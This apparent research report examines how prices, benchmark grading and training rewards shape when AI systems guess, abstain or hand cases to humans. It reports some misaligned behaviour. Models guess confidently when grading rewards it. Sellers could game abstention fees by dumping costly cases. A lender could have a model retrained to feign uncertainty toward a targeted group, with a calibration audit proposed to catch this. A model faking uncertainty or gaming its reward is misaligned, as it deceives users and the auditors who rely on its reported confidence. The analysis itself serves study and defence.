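Buyers also can't always hire people quickly. If the staff can handle only 60 queries a day, the backlog grows by 90 a day, and 450 customers are waiting after five days. A handover is worth less to someone who has to wait a week for it. In the running example, if waiting lowers the value of a handover from $60 to $20, q* falls from 0.92 to 0.84. The best threshold therefore depends on how many staff are available, which the seller may not know.

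### Does the reviewer's pay decide whether review works?

Staff with too many cases can also keep up by checking less carefully, which is especially easy when they only have to approve the AI's suggested answer. If a WISeR contractor paid its clinicians a flat $50 per review, for example, they would earn as much for agreeing after two minutes as for spending 20 minutes checking the records.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this choice with a formula much like the one for q*. Suppose a reviewer working alone would be right with probability p, at an effort worth e. A reviewer who cares only about their own pay and effort accepts the AI's answer if its chance of being right is at least

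p − e / S,

where S is the reviewer's reward for a correct decision plus their penalty for a wrong one.

If the reviewer's effort costs $2 and they have $10 at stake, they will accept answers from an AI that is up to 20 percentage points less accurate than they are. If they had $500 at stake, like the people served in the running example, the gap would be only 0.4 points. Overreliance on AI, where people accept its answer when they would have done better alone, can therefore be a rational response to pay. In theory, a bonus for each correct answer the reviewer works out alone would remove the bias. The bonus would be e/p, the cost of effort divided by the reviewer's chance of being right, which is $2.50 if they are right 80% of the time.

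Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people recruited online, with 60 in each of three groups. The participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw an AI's suggestion and a rough indication of its confidence, and could accept the suggestion or classify the photograph themselves. The maximum payout was £1.80 under all three payment rules.

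| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 3p, plus 6p if solved alone on those images |
| AI suggestions accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Average number of images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

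The bonus on every image greatly changed what people clicked, but slightly lowered their accuracy. Some people gamed the bonus by choosing to solve the task and then submitting the AI's suggestion. When people in this group chose to solve, their answer matched the AI's 38% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some of these matches were probably honest agreement, but several participants said openly that they wanted the money.

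The targeted bonus worked better, raising accuracy by more than seven points on the images where people tend to do better than the AI and human review is most useful. But it also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. For an employer with a long queue, the small gain in accuracy might not be worth the delay.

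The overall differences in accuracy are only about one percentage point. They are statistically significant in the researchers' tests, but groups of 60 are too small to make them strong evidence. The large changes in how often people accepted the AI's suggestion are more convincing. The participants were labelling pictures for pennies, and their mistakes carried no penalty and could harm nobody. A radiologist's training, professional reputation and possible exposure to a lawsuit all increase S. The targeted bonus also depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated, because it gives people no extra reason to check a confident mistake.

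American insurers already pay doctors for some work of this kind. In *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (Shryock, 2026), Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, gives the example of remote monitoring. Patients measure their blood pressure or blood sugar at home, an AI flags readings that need attention, and the doctor receives a fee for reviewing them. Pearson expects more such payments, but warns that people find it hard to stay focused when they rely heavily on AI.

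The quality of review also affects how often a system should defer. In the running example, the human was right 96% of the time and cost $20 per case, so q* was 0.92. If a low flat fee leads to a quick check that costs $5 and is right only 88% of the time, q* falls to 0.87. The system should then answer more cases itself, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

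## Do models guess because of prices or because of how they are trained and tested?

Radiologists and GPs change what they do when their pay changes. A language model is not paid, but its developers train it to score well, and a scoring rule can reward guessing even if nobody charges for the answers. If models guess because of how they are scored, changing the price of an answer may do little to stop them.

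*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question and loses nothing by guessing. The model's guess is often a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which sells answers by the token, but the paper doesn't discuss prices.

### Right-or-wrong grading

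Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability q of being right, a guess scores q on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. A full refund gives the seller the same incentive in the small model.

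Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a wrong answer may score higher than an abstention.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" presents grading as only one cause of guessing. A model first learns to predict text, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could use to work out the ones it has rarely seen. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but often doesn't, and the paper blames grading for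 this.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when q is above t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. For a threshold of 0.92, the best one in the running example, the penalty would be 11.5 points. This matches the $12.50 error penalty in the small model, where the seller kept the $1 price.

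A high target works only if the answer key is reliable. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark. If the answer key were wrong that often, graders would mark even a perfect model right only 93.5% of the time. With a target of 0.95, that model would score best by never answering.

### What happened when the scoring changed

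In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then added that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
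|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the questions didn't mention the scoring, o4-mini ranked above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its accuracy above o4-mini's. Only about 9% of its extra answers were right, compared with about 43% of its original answers, so its abstentions had been fairly well chosen.

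The same paper shows how accuracy scores can discourage a company from reducing errors. Four larger models answered each question twice, compared the answers and abstained if they disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

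This check runs the model three times instead of once, so a seller that charges by the token would get more revenue per question. A company that left out the check to protect its accuracy score would give up that extra revenue.

The models were still overconfident when they knew the penalty. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better answering "I don't know" to every question.

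#### Benchmarks that penalise errors

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a knowledge benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis. Its score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions, and an abstention counts as 0. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right, yet in the original tests all but one model attempted at least 65% of the questions.

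On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. But its score is 46, which implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54. It gives wrong answers to 11% of the questions it doesn't get right, and abstains or gives a partial answer on the rest. These figures imply that it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

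Claude is ahead by nine points on accuracy, but Gemini is ahead by eight when one point is deducted for each error. If three points were deducted, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about 2. Google and Anthropic both charge developers by the token, so models sold under that pricing can evidently differ greatly in how much they guess.

It is less clear that the benchmark has made models abstain more. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, with 57% right and, by the same calculation, 37% wrong. By September, the most accurate model listed was Claude Fable 5.1, with 67% right and 24% wrong. The share of questions these leaders answered fully, rightly or wrongly, fell only from 94% to 91%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from more correct answers rather than more abstention.

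### What happened when the training reward changed

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that changing how a benchmark scores answers directly affects a model's training only where the benchmark is also used as training data. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is used this way, and its usual reward is zero for any reply without the right number.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several replies to each question, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn zero, training on a question the model always gets wrong can't teach it to abstain. *TruthRL* (2025) instead gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. When every reply to a question was wrong or an abstention, the model learned to abstain more.

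*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a more generous rule, which gives 1 point for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. Before training with this rule, Qwen3-8B, a free, downloadable model, rarely abstained. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a factual test, and 27.5% in GPQA, a science test.

In the small model, equal pay for answers and handovers makes the seller hand over everything. The trained model still gave its confident answers because, according to the paper, this let it earn the reward with the least change to its existing behaviour. A company paid the same for either outcome might hand over those cases too.

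#### One model for several thresholds

A fixed reward sets a single confidence threshold for answering, but buyers need different thresholds for questions about opening hours and questions about doses of medicine. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to follow whatever target the user states, using the penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers. An earlier attempt by other researchers failed because the model abstained about equally often at every target.

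He and colleagues traced the failure to a routine step in the training method. For each group of replies to a question, the method subtracts the average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose half of the replies are wrong and half are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, which become −1 and +1 after this step. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are −9 and 0, which also become −1 and +1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and few groups contained all three.

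They removed the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties, which had made training unstable. They then tested a small, four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on eight benchmarks.

| | Target of 10% | Target of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 19% | 49% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 68% | 81% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | about 55% | about 41% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 26% | about 10% |

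The last two rows follow from the first two. Raising the target removed more wrong answers than right ones, but accuracy still fell well short of 90%, partly because the model remained overconfident about obscure facts. The model lost little knowledge through the training. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards.

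Another method, RLCR, rewards calibration instead. The model states a confidence with each answer and loses points equal to the square of the gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). A wrong answer loses the model 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.01 points at 10%. The model always answers, so somebody else must decide which answers to withhold.

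He and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method on a larger model, withholding any RLCR answer whose confidence was below the target. Accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 2.5 percentage points with RLCR and 0.1 with their method.

These experiments show that rewards can greatly change how often models abstain without any change in price. They don't show which rewards companies use for the models they sell, or why.

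### Telling the two explanations apart

Training rewards change a model directly, while prices have an effect only when the seller responds to them, perhaps by choosing different rewards, releasing a wordier version or advertising a different score. The two explanations overlap, since a company may train for accuracy because accurate models sell.

Sellers also advertise low error rates. OpenAI included a hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI changed the figure from 4.2% to 2% and said its fixes were meant to give its best estimate of the model's performance. Buyers can't easily check such a number, but including it in the announcement suggests that OpenAI expects caution to attract buyers too.

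Several comparisons could help to separate the explanations:

| Comparison | If prices cause guessing | If grading causes guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Short and long answers, sold by the token | More guessing where a guess is long | Guessing in both |
| Free, downloadable models and paid ones | Less guessing by free models | Similar guessing after similar training |
| One model sold by the token and by subscription | More guessing where each answer earns more | The same amount of guessing |
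| One product before and after a new contract | A change soon afterwards | No change until someone retrains the model |

The first comparison is evidence against token prices as the main cause of guessing. A bare guess at a birthday uses slightly fewer tokens than "I don't know", so it earns slightly less, yet models still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. Grading answers only as right or wrong would explain this behavior.

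Free models often guess too. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of models for Arabic and English, compares how often these and other models guess instead of abstaining when they fail to answer a question correctly. Most of the open models in the comparison, and two of the three leading commercial ones, guessed almost every time, while the Jais 3 models usually abstained.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), the free models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly. Llama was wrong on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, which leaves abstention rates of about 31% and 3%. Neither developer earns a fee when someone runs a downloaded copy, so a per-answer price can't explain the difference. But developers of free models may still want high scores to attract users or sell other services, so commercial motives could still contribute.

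A fair test of the third comparison would send the same questions to the same model through its app and its developer interface, with web search switched off. It should keep each product's hidden instructions, because a seller can respond to a price by changing what it writes in them. Those instructions could have a large effect, since adding one instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%.

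Intercom began charging for some handoffs in March 2026, and that change would suit the last comparison. Price seems more likely to affect a product like Fin than its underlying language model, because Intercom can change when Fin escalates without retraining a model.

### Do users prefer a confident wrong answer?

Users may want an answer even when it is doubtful, which would give sellers a reason to let models guess under any price. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this with 599 people in the United States. Each participant read 18 questions with prepared AI replies, some correct and some deliberately false. For most participants, two or four of the replies were statements that the AI was unable to answer, with or without a short reason. The researchers call these refusals, but in this report's terms they are abstentions.

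On a scale from 1 to 5, the reported averages imply a satisfaction of about 3.8 with correct answers, 3.0 with false ones and 1.2 with unexplained abstentions. People preferred false answers to abstentions even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with abstentions to 1.9 when there were only two abstentions, but made no clear difference when there were four.

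Companies often use people's ratings of replies to train models. If they used these participants' ratings as rewards, a model would do better to guess even when it was certain to be wrong, because the participants rated false answers above abstentions. Right-or-wrong grading at least scores the two equally. OpenAI's published guidance for its models, as Kalai and colleagues note, ranks abstaining above answering wrongly, which is the opposite of what the participants preferred.

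The abstentions also didn't make the AI's other answers seem more accurate, so a seller can't assume that customers will notice its caution and trust it more. But occasional abstention didn't lower satisfaction much. Average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.21 for people who saw two explained abstentions and 3.38 for those who saw none.

The participants had little reason to care whether the answers were true, because they hadn't asked the questions and lost nothing by believing a false reply. The findings may therefore not apply well to a patient or a business that is later harmed by a false answer.

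A seller can also add a warning to a doubtful answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to check an answer themselves. A seller that charges per answer could be more honest about doubt by adding such a warning, and would still be paid.

People become more careful when they are penalised for mistakes. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. Participants with access to the AI almost never said "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made them follow the AI less and abstain more, though they still abstained far less than people without the AI.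 A preference for confident answers may therefore weaken when users bear the consequences of errors, but it probably won't disappear.

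## Which payment rules would make well-judged abstention profitable?

Buyers rarely control how a developer trains or tests a model, but they do negotiate prices. For pay on success, one addition to the price gives exactly the right threshold. In the small model, a seller that earns p only for correct answers has a threshold equal to the abstention fee divided by p. The buyer can therefore get the best threshold by paying a fee of

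a = q* × p

for each handover. In the running example, where q* is 0.92 and the price is $1, the fee is 92 cents.

With this fee, the seller answers 800 of the 1,000 cases in the running example, gets 784 right and hands over the other 200. It earns $968, and the people served get the best possible result. But a seller without a working system could earn $920, only $48 less, by handing over all 1,000 cases. If the system must work out an answer before it can tell how confident it is, and each attempt costs 10 cents, the $100 computing cost exceeds that $48 gain, and the seller earns more by replying "I don't know" to everyone.

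A smaller fee works if the buyer also charges a penalty, l, for errors. Any combination with a = p − (1 − q*)l gives the same result, by the formula for the seller's threshold. In the table, a $1 penalty is the same as a full refund.

| Abstention fee | Error penalty | Income at the best threshold | Income from handing over everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.92 | $1.00 | $968 | $920 | $48 |
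| $0.50 | $6.25 | $800 | $500 | $300 |
| None | $12.50 | $600 | $0 | $600 |

All three rules set the threshold at 0.92, but the seller gains much more from running a good system when the penalty is large. A buyer therefore has reason to set the penalty as high as it can collect, and to use a fee for the rest.

### Double or nothing

On crowdsourcing platforms, people label images or transcribe text for small sums. Those who post the tasks can reward workers but not fine them. Pay usually depends on how many questions a worker completes, so workers guess when they are unsure. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) looked for a payment rule that would make workers skip any question on which their confidence is below a chosen threshold, T.

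The requester mixes in a few check questions whose answers it already knows. Each worker starts with a small bonus. A correct answer to a check question multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a skip multiplies it by 1, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0. With a threshold T of 50% and three check questions, the bonus might start at 10 cents and double with each correct answer, up to 80 cents, but a single wrong answer would reduce it to zero.

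To see why this sets the threshold at T, take one check question and let K be the bonus that the worker expects from the others. Skipping the question leaves K. Answering it gives K/T with probability q and nothing otherwise, which averages

qK/T.

This is more than K exactly when q is above T. If the worker's chances on different questions are independent, the same comparison applies to each question separately. The worker can't tell which questions are checks, so the comparison applies to all of them. Since qK/T grows with q, the worker also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

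Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that works if the requester also accepts a modest condition, which they call the no-free-lunch axiom. Under this axiom, a worker who gets every attempted check question wrong receives only the minimum payment, here zero. The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly T, for whom answering and skipping must be worth the same:

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

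If a worker gets one check question wrong and skips the others, the axiom sets the pay at zero. If the worker had also answered one of the skipped questions, the left side of the equation would still have to equal zero. Pay can't be negative, so it must be zero whether that extra answer was right or wrong. Repeating this step for each skipped question shows that one error always cancels the whole bonus. The error term therefore drops out of the equation, which makes a right answer worth 1/T times as much as a skip, as in the rule above.

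A stricter condition, under which workers who skip everything also get only the minimum, is impossible to meet because a worker who knew very little would then lose nothing by guessing. Without fines, a buyer therefore has to pay something for complete abstention, and Shah and Zhou's rule makes that payment as small as possible for a given maximum bonus. In the 80-cent example, a worker who skipped everything would get 10 cents, compared with 40 cents under an ordinary abstention fee with pay added up question by question.

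#### Would it work for an AI seller?

A buyer of AI could use old cases with known outcomes as checks. If it mixed 50 into the running example, with a threshold of 0.92, a seller that always abstained would receive about 1.5% of the maximum payment, while one that ran its system properly would average about 20%. That is 13 times as much, whereas the difference under the simple fee is 5%. But about 55% of the time, even the seller that ran its system properly would make at least one error on the checks and so earn nothing. With ten checks, this risk falls to 15%, but the seller that always abstains gets 43% of the maximum.

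A large company could accept such a gamble if it repeated every week, since good and bad weeks would average out. It would worry more about a buyer who left partway through a batch. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) studies payments for clients who may leave at any time. The final payment depends on the signs of quality seen so far, and is meant to give the provider a reason to keep up its effort even though it doesn't know when the client will leave.

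The evidence on Shah and Zhou's rule comes from human workers. In 2013 they tested it on Amazon Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, such as recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds and transcribing blurred text. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form and earned a fixed sum for each check question they got right, 35 could skip questions under the multiplying bonus, and 35 could also state how confident they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and in most tasks they cost no more.

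Some of that improvement is automatic, because people who skip hard questions are left with easier ones. Shah and Zhou therefore also combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. Groups that could skip still usually made fewer errors, and in many comparisons they made at most half as many. However, the ordinary form had no skip button, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the button from that of the bonus. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and doubt that moderate changes in the payment amounts would have altered them much. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that workers' thresholds were close to T.

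### Penalties, guarantees and liability

A company, unlike a crowd worker, can agree to pay for its errors. If the buyer finds a share d of them and charges L for each one it finds, the average penalty per error is dL. The best threshold requires an average penalty of $12.50, so the buyer must charge $25 per error found if it finds half of them, and $125 if it finds one in ten.

Contracts often cap such sums, in which case an abstention fee can fill the gap. The fee that gives the best threshold is

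a = p − (1 − q*)dL.

If the cap is $50 and the buyer finds one error in ten, the average penalty per error is $5, and without an abstention fee the seller's threshold would be 0.80. A fee of 60 cents brings it back to 0.92. If the buyer can only demand a refund for the errors it finds, the fee has to be 99.2 cents. A seller with a good system then earns only $4.80 more per 1,000 cases than one that hands over every answer, so an abstention fee is a poor substitute for checking answers.

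A seller can pay compensation only up to the value of its assets. This limit is especially important for software, because one faulty version can cause the same mistake in many clinics at once. If a company with $1 million owes $1,000 for each missed diagnosis, it has nothing left to pay for any miss after the first thousand.

Insurance makes more money available to the people harmed, but it can remove the seller's reason for caution. If the insurer pays for every error and charges the same premium regardless, an error costs the seller nothing extra. The premium has to rise with the number of errors, or the seller has to bear part of each loss. Insurance can also encourage too many handovers, because an operator may save on insurance charges by having its system hand over more tasks. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging the operator for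 each handover. The insurer can set this charge high enough to remove the gain without knowing what a completed task is worth to the operator. Whether a handover should earn or cost money therefore depends on the other payments in the contract.

Many guarantees are too small to affect the threshold. Parikh and Helmchen mention a heart implant maker that has offered rebates of up to 45% if a patient needs another procedure. An AI seller that earned nothing by abstaining would still answer everything under such a guarantee, or even under a full refund.

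#### Who is liable for a medical error?

Liability for a missed disease can be far larger than a rebate, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that most AI vendors disclaim it and leave it with the physician. IDx-DR is an exception, and the commentary *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, which presents its maker's position, argues that this helps doctors accept the product. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* mentions that an autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy carries malpractice insurance.

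The commentary describes the American Medical Association's policy as requiring makers to accept liability. *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use in screening*, a consensus statement by retina specialists, describes it as recommending that they accept liability and hold insurance. The second description seems more accurate, because the association is a professional body whose policy isn't law.

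Writers on liability for medical AI often distinguish between AI that decides and AI that advises. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a systematic review, finds no settled answer on who should be liable. It reports the view that makers should be liable for autonomous systems that clinics use properly, while clinicians should remain liable when they can judge the output independently. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* similarly finds that most legal experts hold the doctor responsible when AI only makes a suggestion.

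This distinction gives a seller a way around the penalty. When its system is unsure about a scan, the seller could label the guess as a suggestion for a doctor to confirm. It could then still bill for an output, and the doctor would bear the liability. A buyer could prevent this by paying no more for such a suggestion than for a handover.

### Paying for measured quality

A buyer can also pay according to a quality score. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes contracts of this kind to address a different problem with token prices, that a seller can secretly use a cheaper model and keep the savings. An automated evaluator scores each text, and the seller never owes the buyer money, however low the score.

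Suppose the better model costs the seller $1 more per job, and 80% of its work passes a quality test, compared with 30% for the cheaper model. At $2 per pass, the better model earns the seller an expected $1.60 per job, or $0.60 after the extra cost, and the cheaper model also earns $0.60. Any payment above $2 makes the better model more profitable. The minimum payment is the extra cost divided by the difference in pass rates, so it rises as the pass rates get closer.

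Saig and colleagues calculated such payments from published test results for models in the Llama family. The contract for an easier set of programming problems cost more than the one for a harder set, because the models' pass rates were closer together on the easier set. When the buyer knew only an upper limit on the seller's costs, it had to pay about 15% more. These calculations don't show how a real seller would respond.

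For programming problems, the contract pays for a pass and nothing for a failure, so an honest "I can't solve this" earns as little as a broken program. The contracts for conversation are more promising. Saig and colleagues used scores from 1 to 10 and found that one of the best simple contracts paid nothing for the lowest score, a basic sum for the middle scores and extra for the highest.

A buyer could adapt this by paying the basic sum for an abstention, the top sum for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The seller's threshold would then be the basic sum divided by the top sum. But this works only if the evaluator can recognise errors and doesn't treat every "I don't know" as a poor reply.

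Evaluation also costs money, and saving on it can put abstention at a disadvantage. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give an example of a contract in which the buyer inspects only short replies, paying 47 cents for a short reply the evaluator likes and 3 cents for any long reply. The contract is meant to make the seller use a stronger model, but "I don't know" is short and would probably fail the inspection, while a long wrong answer would earn 3 cents. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies contracts in which the buyer chooses when to pay for an inspection. A buyer who cares about abstention would want to inspect some long replies as well.

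### Alternatives to paying per medical exam

Parikh and Helmchen suggest five alternatives to paying for each use of medical AI, partly because paying per use could lead to overuse. Harvard Medical School's *Transforming Healthcare with AI* summarises three strategies that the economist Michael Chernew and two co-authors proposed for Medicare. They worry that high early prices could become permanent. None of these proposals is mainly about abstention, so the table shows inferences about what each would pay for a handover.

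| Proposal | What a handover would earn |
|---|---|
| No separate payment for AI | Nothing from the insurer; the hospital's contract with the seller decides |
| Payment for outcomes | As much as an answer, if the patient does equally well |
| A prize for a system that meets set requirements | Nothing, but an answer would also earn nothing |
| A temporary extra payment for new AI | The extra payment, if a failed exam counts as a use |
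| Higher pay for AI that works for many groups of patients | Depends on how the tests treat missing results |
| One bundled price for the AI and a related service | As much as an answer, before the cost of human work |
| A price based on value | The value of the handover, if anyone measures it |
| Regular price revisions | Depends on the price under revision |

Payment for outcomes looks best for abstention because it depends on the patient's result, not on who produced it, but the sum at stake has to be large enough. Suppose a hospital receives a bonus, B, for each correct diagnosis and pays a specialist $20 for each case the AI hands over. If the specialist is right 96% of the time, the hospital's threshold is 0.96 − 20/B. A $500 bonus gives the best threshold, 0.92. Britain's CQUIN scheme, which Parikh and Helmchen cite as a model, lets health commissioners hold back 2.5% of a hospital's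 payment until it meets agreed goals. For a $2,000 treatment that is $50, and a bonus of that size would give a threshold of only 0.56.

Outcomes are also hard to define. In *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*, Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues (2022) warn that hospitals can learn to satisfy a measure without helping patients. Medicare stopped using patients' pain scores in setting hospital payments because of concern that this encouraged doctors to overprescribe opioids. An AI seller paid for finding disease early might similarly report disease too often.

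Full value-based pricing would solve the threshold problem in theory. In the running example, a seller that received 1% of the value of every result would earn $1 for a correct answer, pay $4 for a wrong one and earn 60 cents for a handover. Its threshold would be 0.92, as it would be with any other fixed share. In practice, prices described as value-based rarely include a charge for harm. If the seller paid nothing for a wrong answer and the other payments stayed the same, its threshold would fall to 0.60.

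A bundled price can discourage handovers to a doctor even though the insurer pays the same amount either way. Suppose an insurer pays a clinic $50 for taking and interpreting an eye photograph. The AI costs the clinic $10, and if it gives no result, a doctor's reading costs another $30. The clinic keeps $40 when the AI answers and $10 when it doesn't, so it has a reason to buy software that guesses.

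Rewarding AI that works for many groups of patients could also go wrong. A system might reach high accuracy in every group by abstaining on most patients from the groups it serves worst. The insurer would need to check how often the system abstains in each group, as well as how accurate it is.

#### A fee schedule for AI

In *Valuing diagnostic AI* (2025), Kirchhoff, Schieder and colleagues propose a public price list modelled on Germany's medical fee schedules. They rate each service on its data, the disease, the clinical question and how much of the work the AI does. The ratings place the service in a tier worth 50, 100 or 150 points, at about 12 euro cents a point. Software that reads a heart tracing and writes a preliminary report would earn €12, and software that only flags abnormal chest X-rays for a radiologist €6.

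The list has no code for a case the AI hands over to a doctor. An insurer could pay for it as the lower kind of service, since the AI has done some sorting but left the diagnosis to the doctor. With €12 for a correct reading, nothing for a wrong one and €6 for a handover, the seller's threshold would be 0.50. Kirchhoff and colleagues would also allow up to double the price for unusually difficult cases that still take a lot of a doctor's time. That could raise the fee for a difficult handover to €12, the same as for a routine answer.

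They illustrate the price with invented but plausible figures. Per 1,000 patients, the AI avoids five missed cases at €2,000 each and 27 false alarms at €150 each, which saves €14,050 for €12,000 in fees. If the AI also charged for patients it gave no result, and the benefit was spread evenly over patients, the insurer would lose money once abstentions passed about 15%. An insurer could use a calculation like this to decide how many paid abstentions to accept.

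### Handing over the wrong cases

Any payment for handovers gives the seller a reason to hand cases over for profit. In 1998 the health economist Randall Ellis described three ways hospitals respond to fixed payments. They give cheap patients too much care ("creaming"), give expensive patients too little ("skimping") and avoid some expensive patients altogether ("dumping"). An abstention fee makes dumping more attractive for an AI seller. Suppose a long case costs 40 cents to answer and the system has a 99% chance of answering it correctly. Under pay on success, answering earns an average of 59 cents after costs, while handing the case over earns the 92-cent fee.

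The buyer can correct this by paying an extra 40 cents for each long case the system attempts, whether or not the answer is right. Somebody other than the seller should decide which cases are long, or the seller can profit by exaggerating how many are. For the same reason, Kirchhoff and colleagues prefer fixed codes to scoring each case afresh.

#### Claimed uncertainty as a cover

A company can also use false uncertainty to turn people away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that doesn't want certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could lead to an investigation for discrimination, so the lender has its model report uncertainty about them and sends them through a slow, demanding review that many will abandon.

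The researchers showed this is easy to do. They retrained models to give almost equal probabilities to every outcome for a chosen group, with slightly more for the correct one. The model still picks the right outcome for these people, but its confidence falls below the threshold. In a test on loan data, they targeted applicants under 35 with low credit scores who were seeking loans for home improvements. Accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after it, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the change.

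An audit of calibration can detect the change, because a model that is right far more often than its confidence implies is underconfident. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor run the model on a set of reference cases and compare its confidence with its accuracy at each confidence level. The company can use a cryptographic technique, the zero-knowledge proof, to prove that the scores came from the model it uses in practice, without revealing the model. The same audit could catch a seller that lowered its system's confidence to collect more abstention fees.

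The method misses the manipulation if the reference cases include too few people from the affected group, and it can't show whether poor calibration is deliberate. For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a model that estimates age from faces, it took 333 seconds per case, or nearly four days for 1,000. Large language models would be harder still. A company could also pass a calibration audit while still setting an unreasonably high threshold for everyone.

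#### Auditing abstentions

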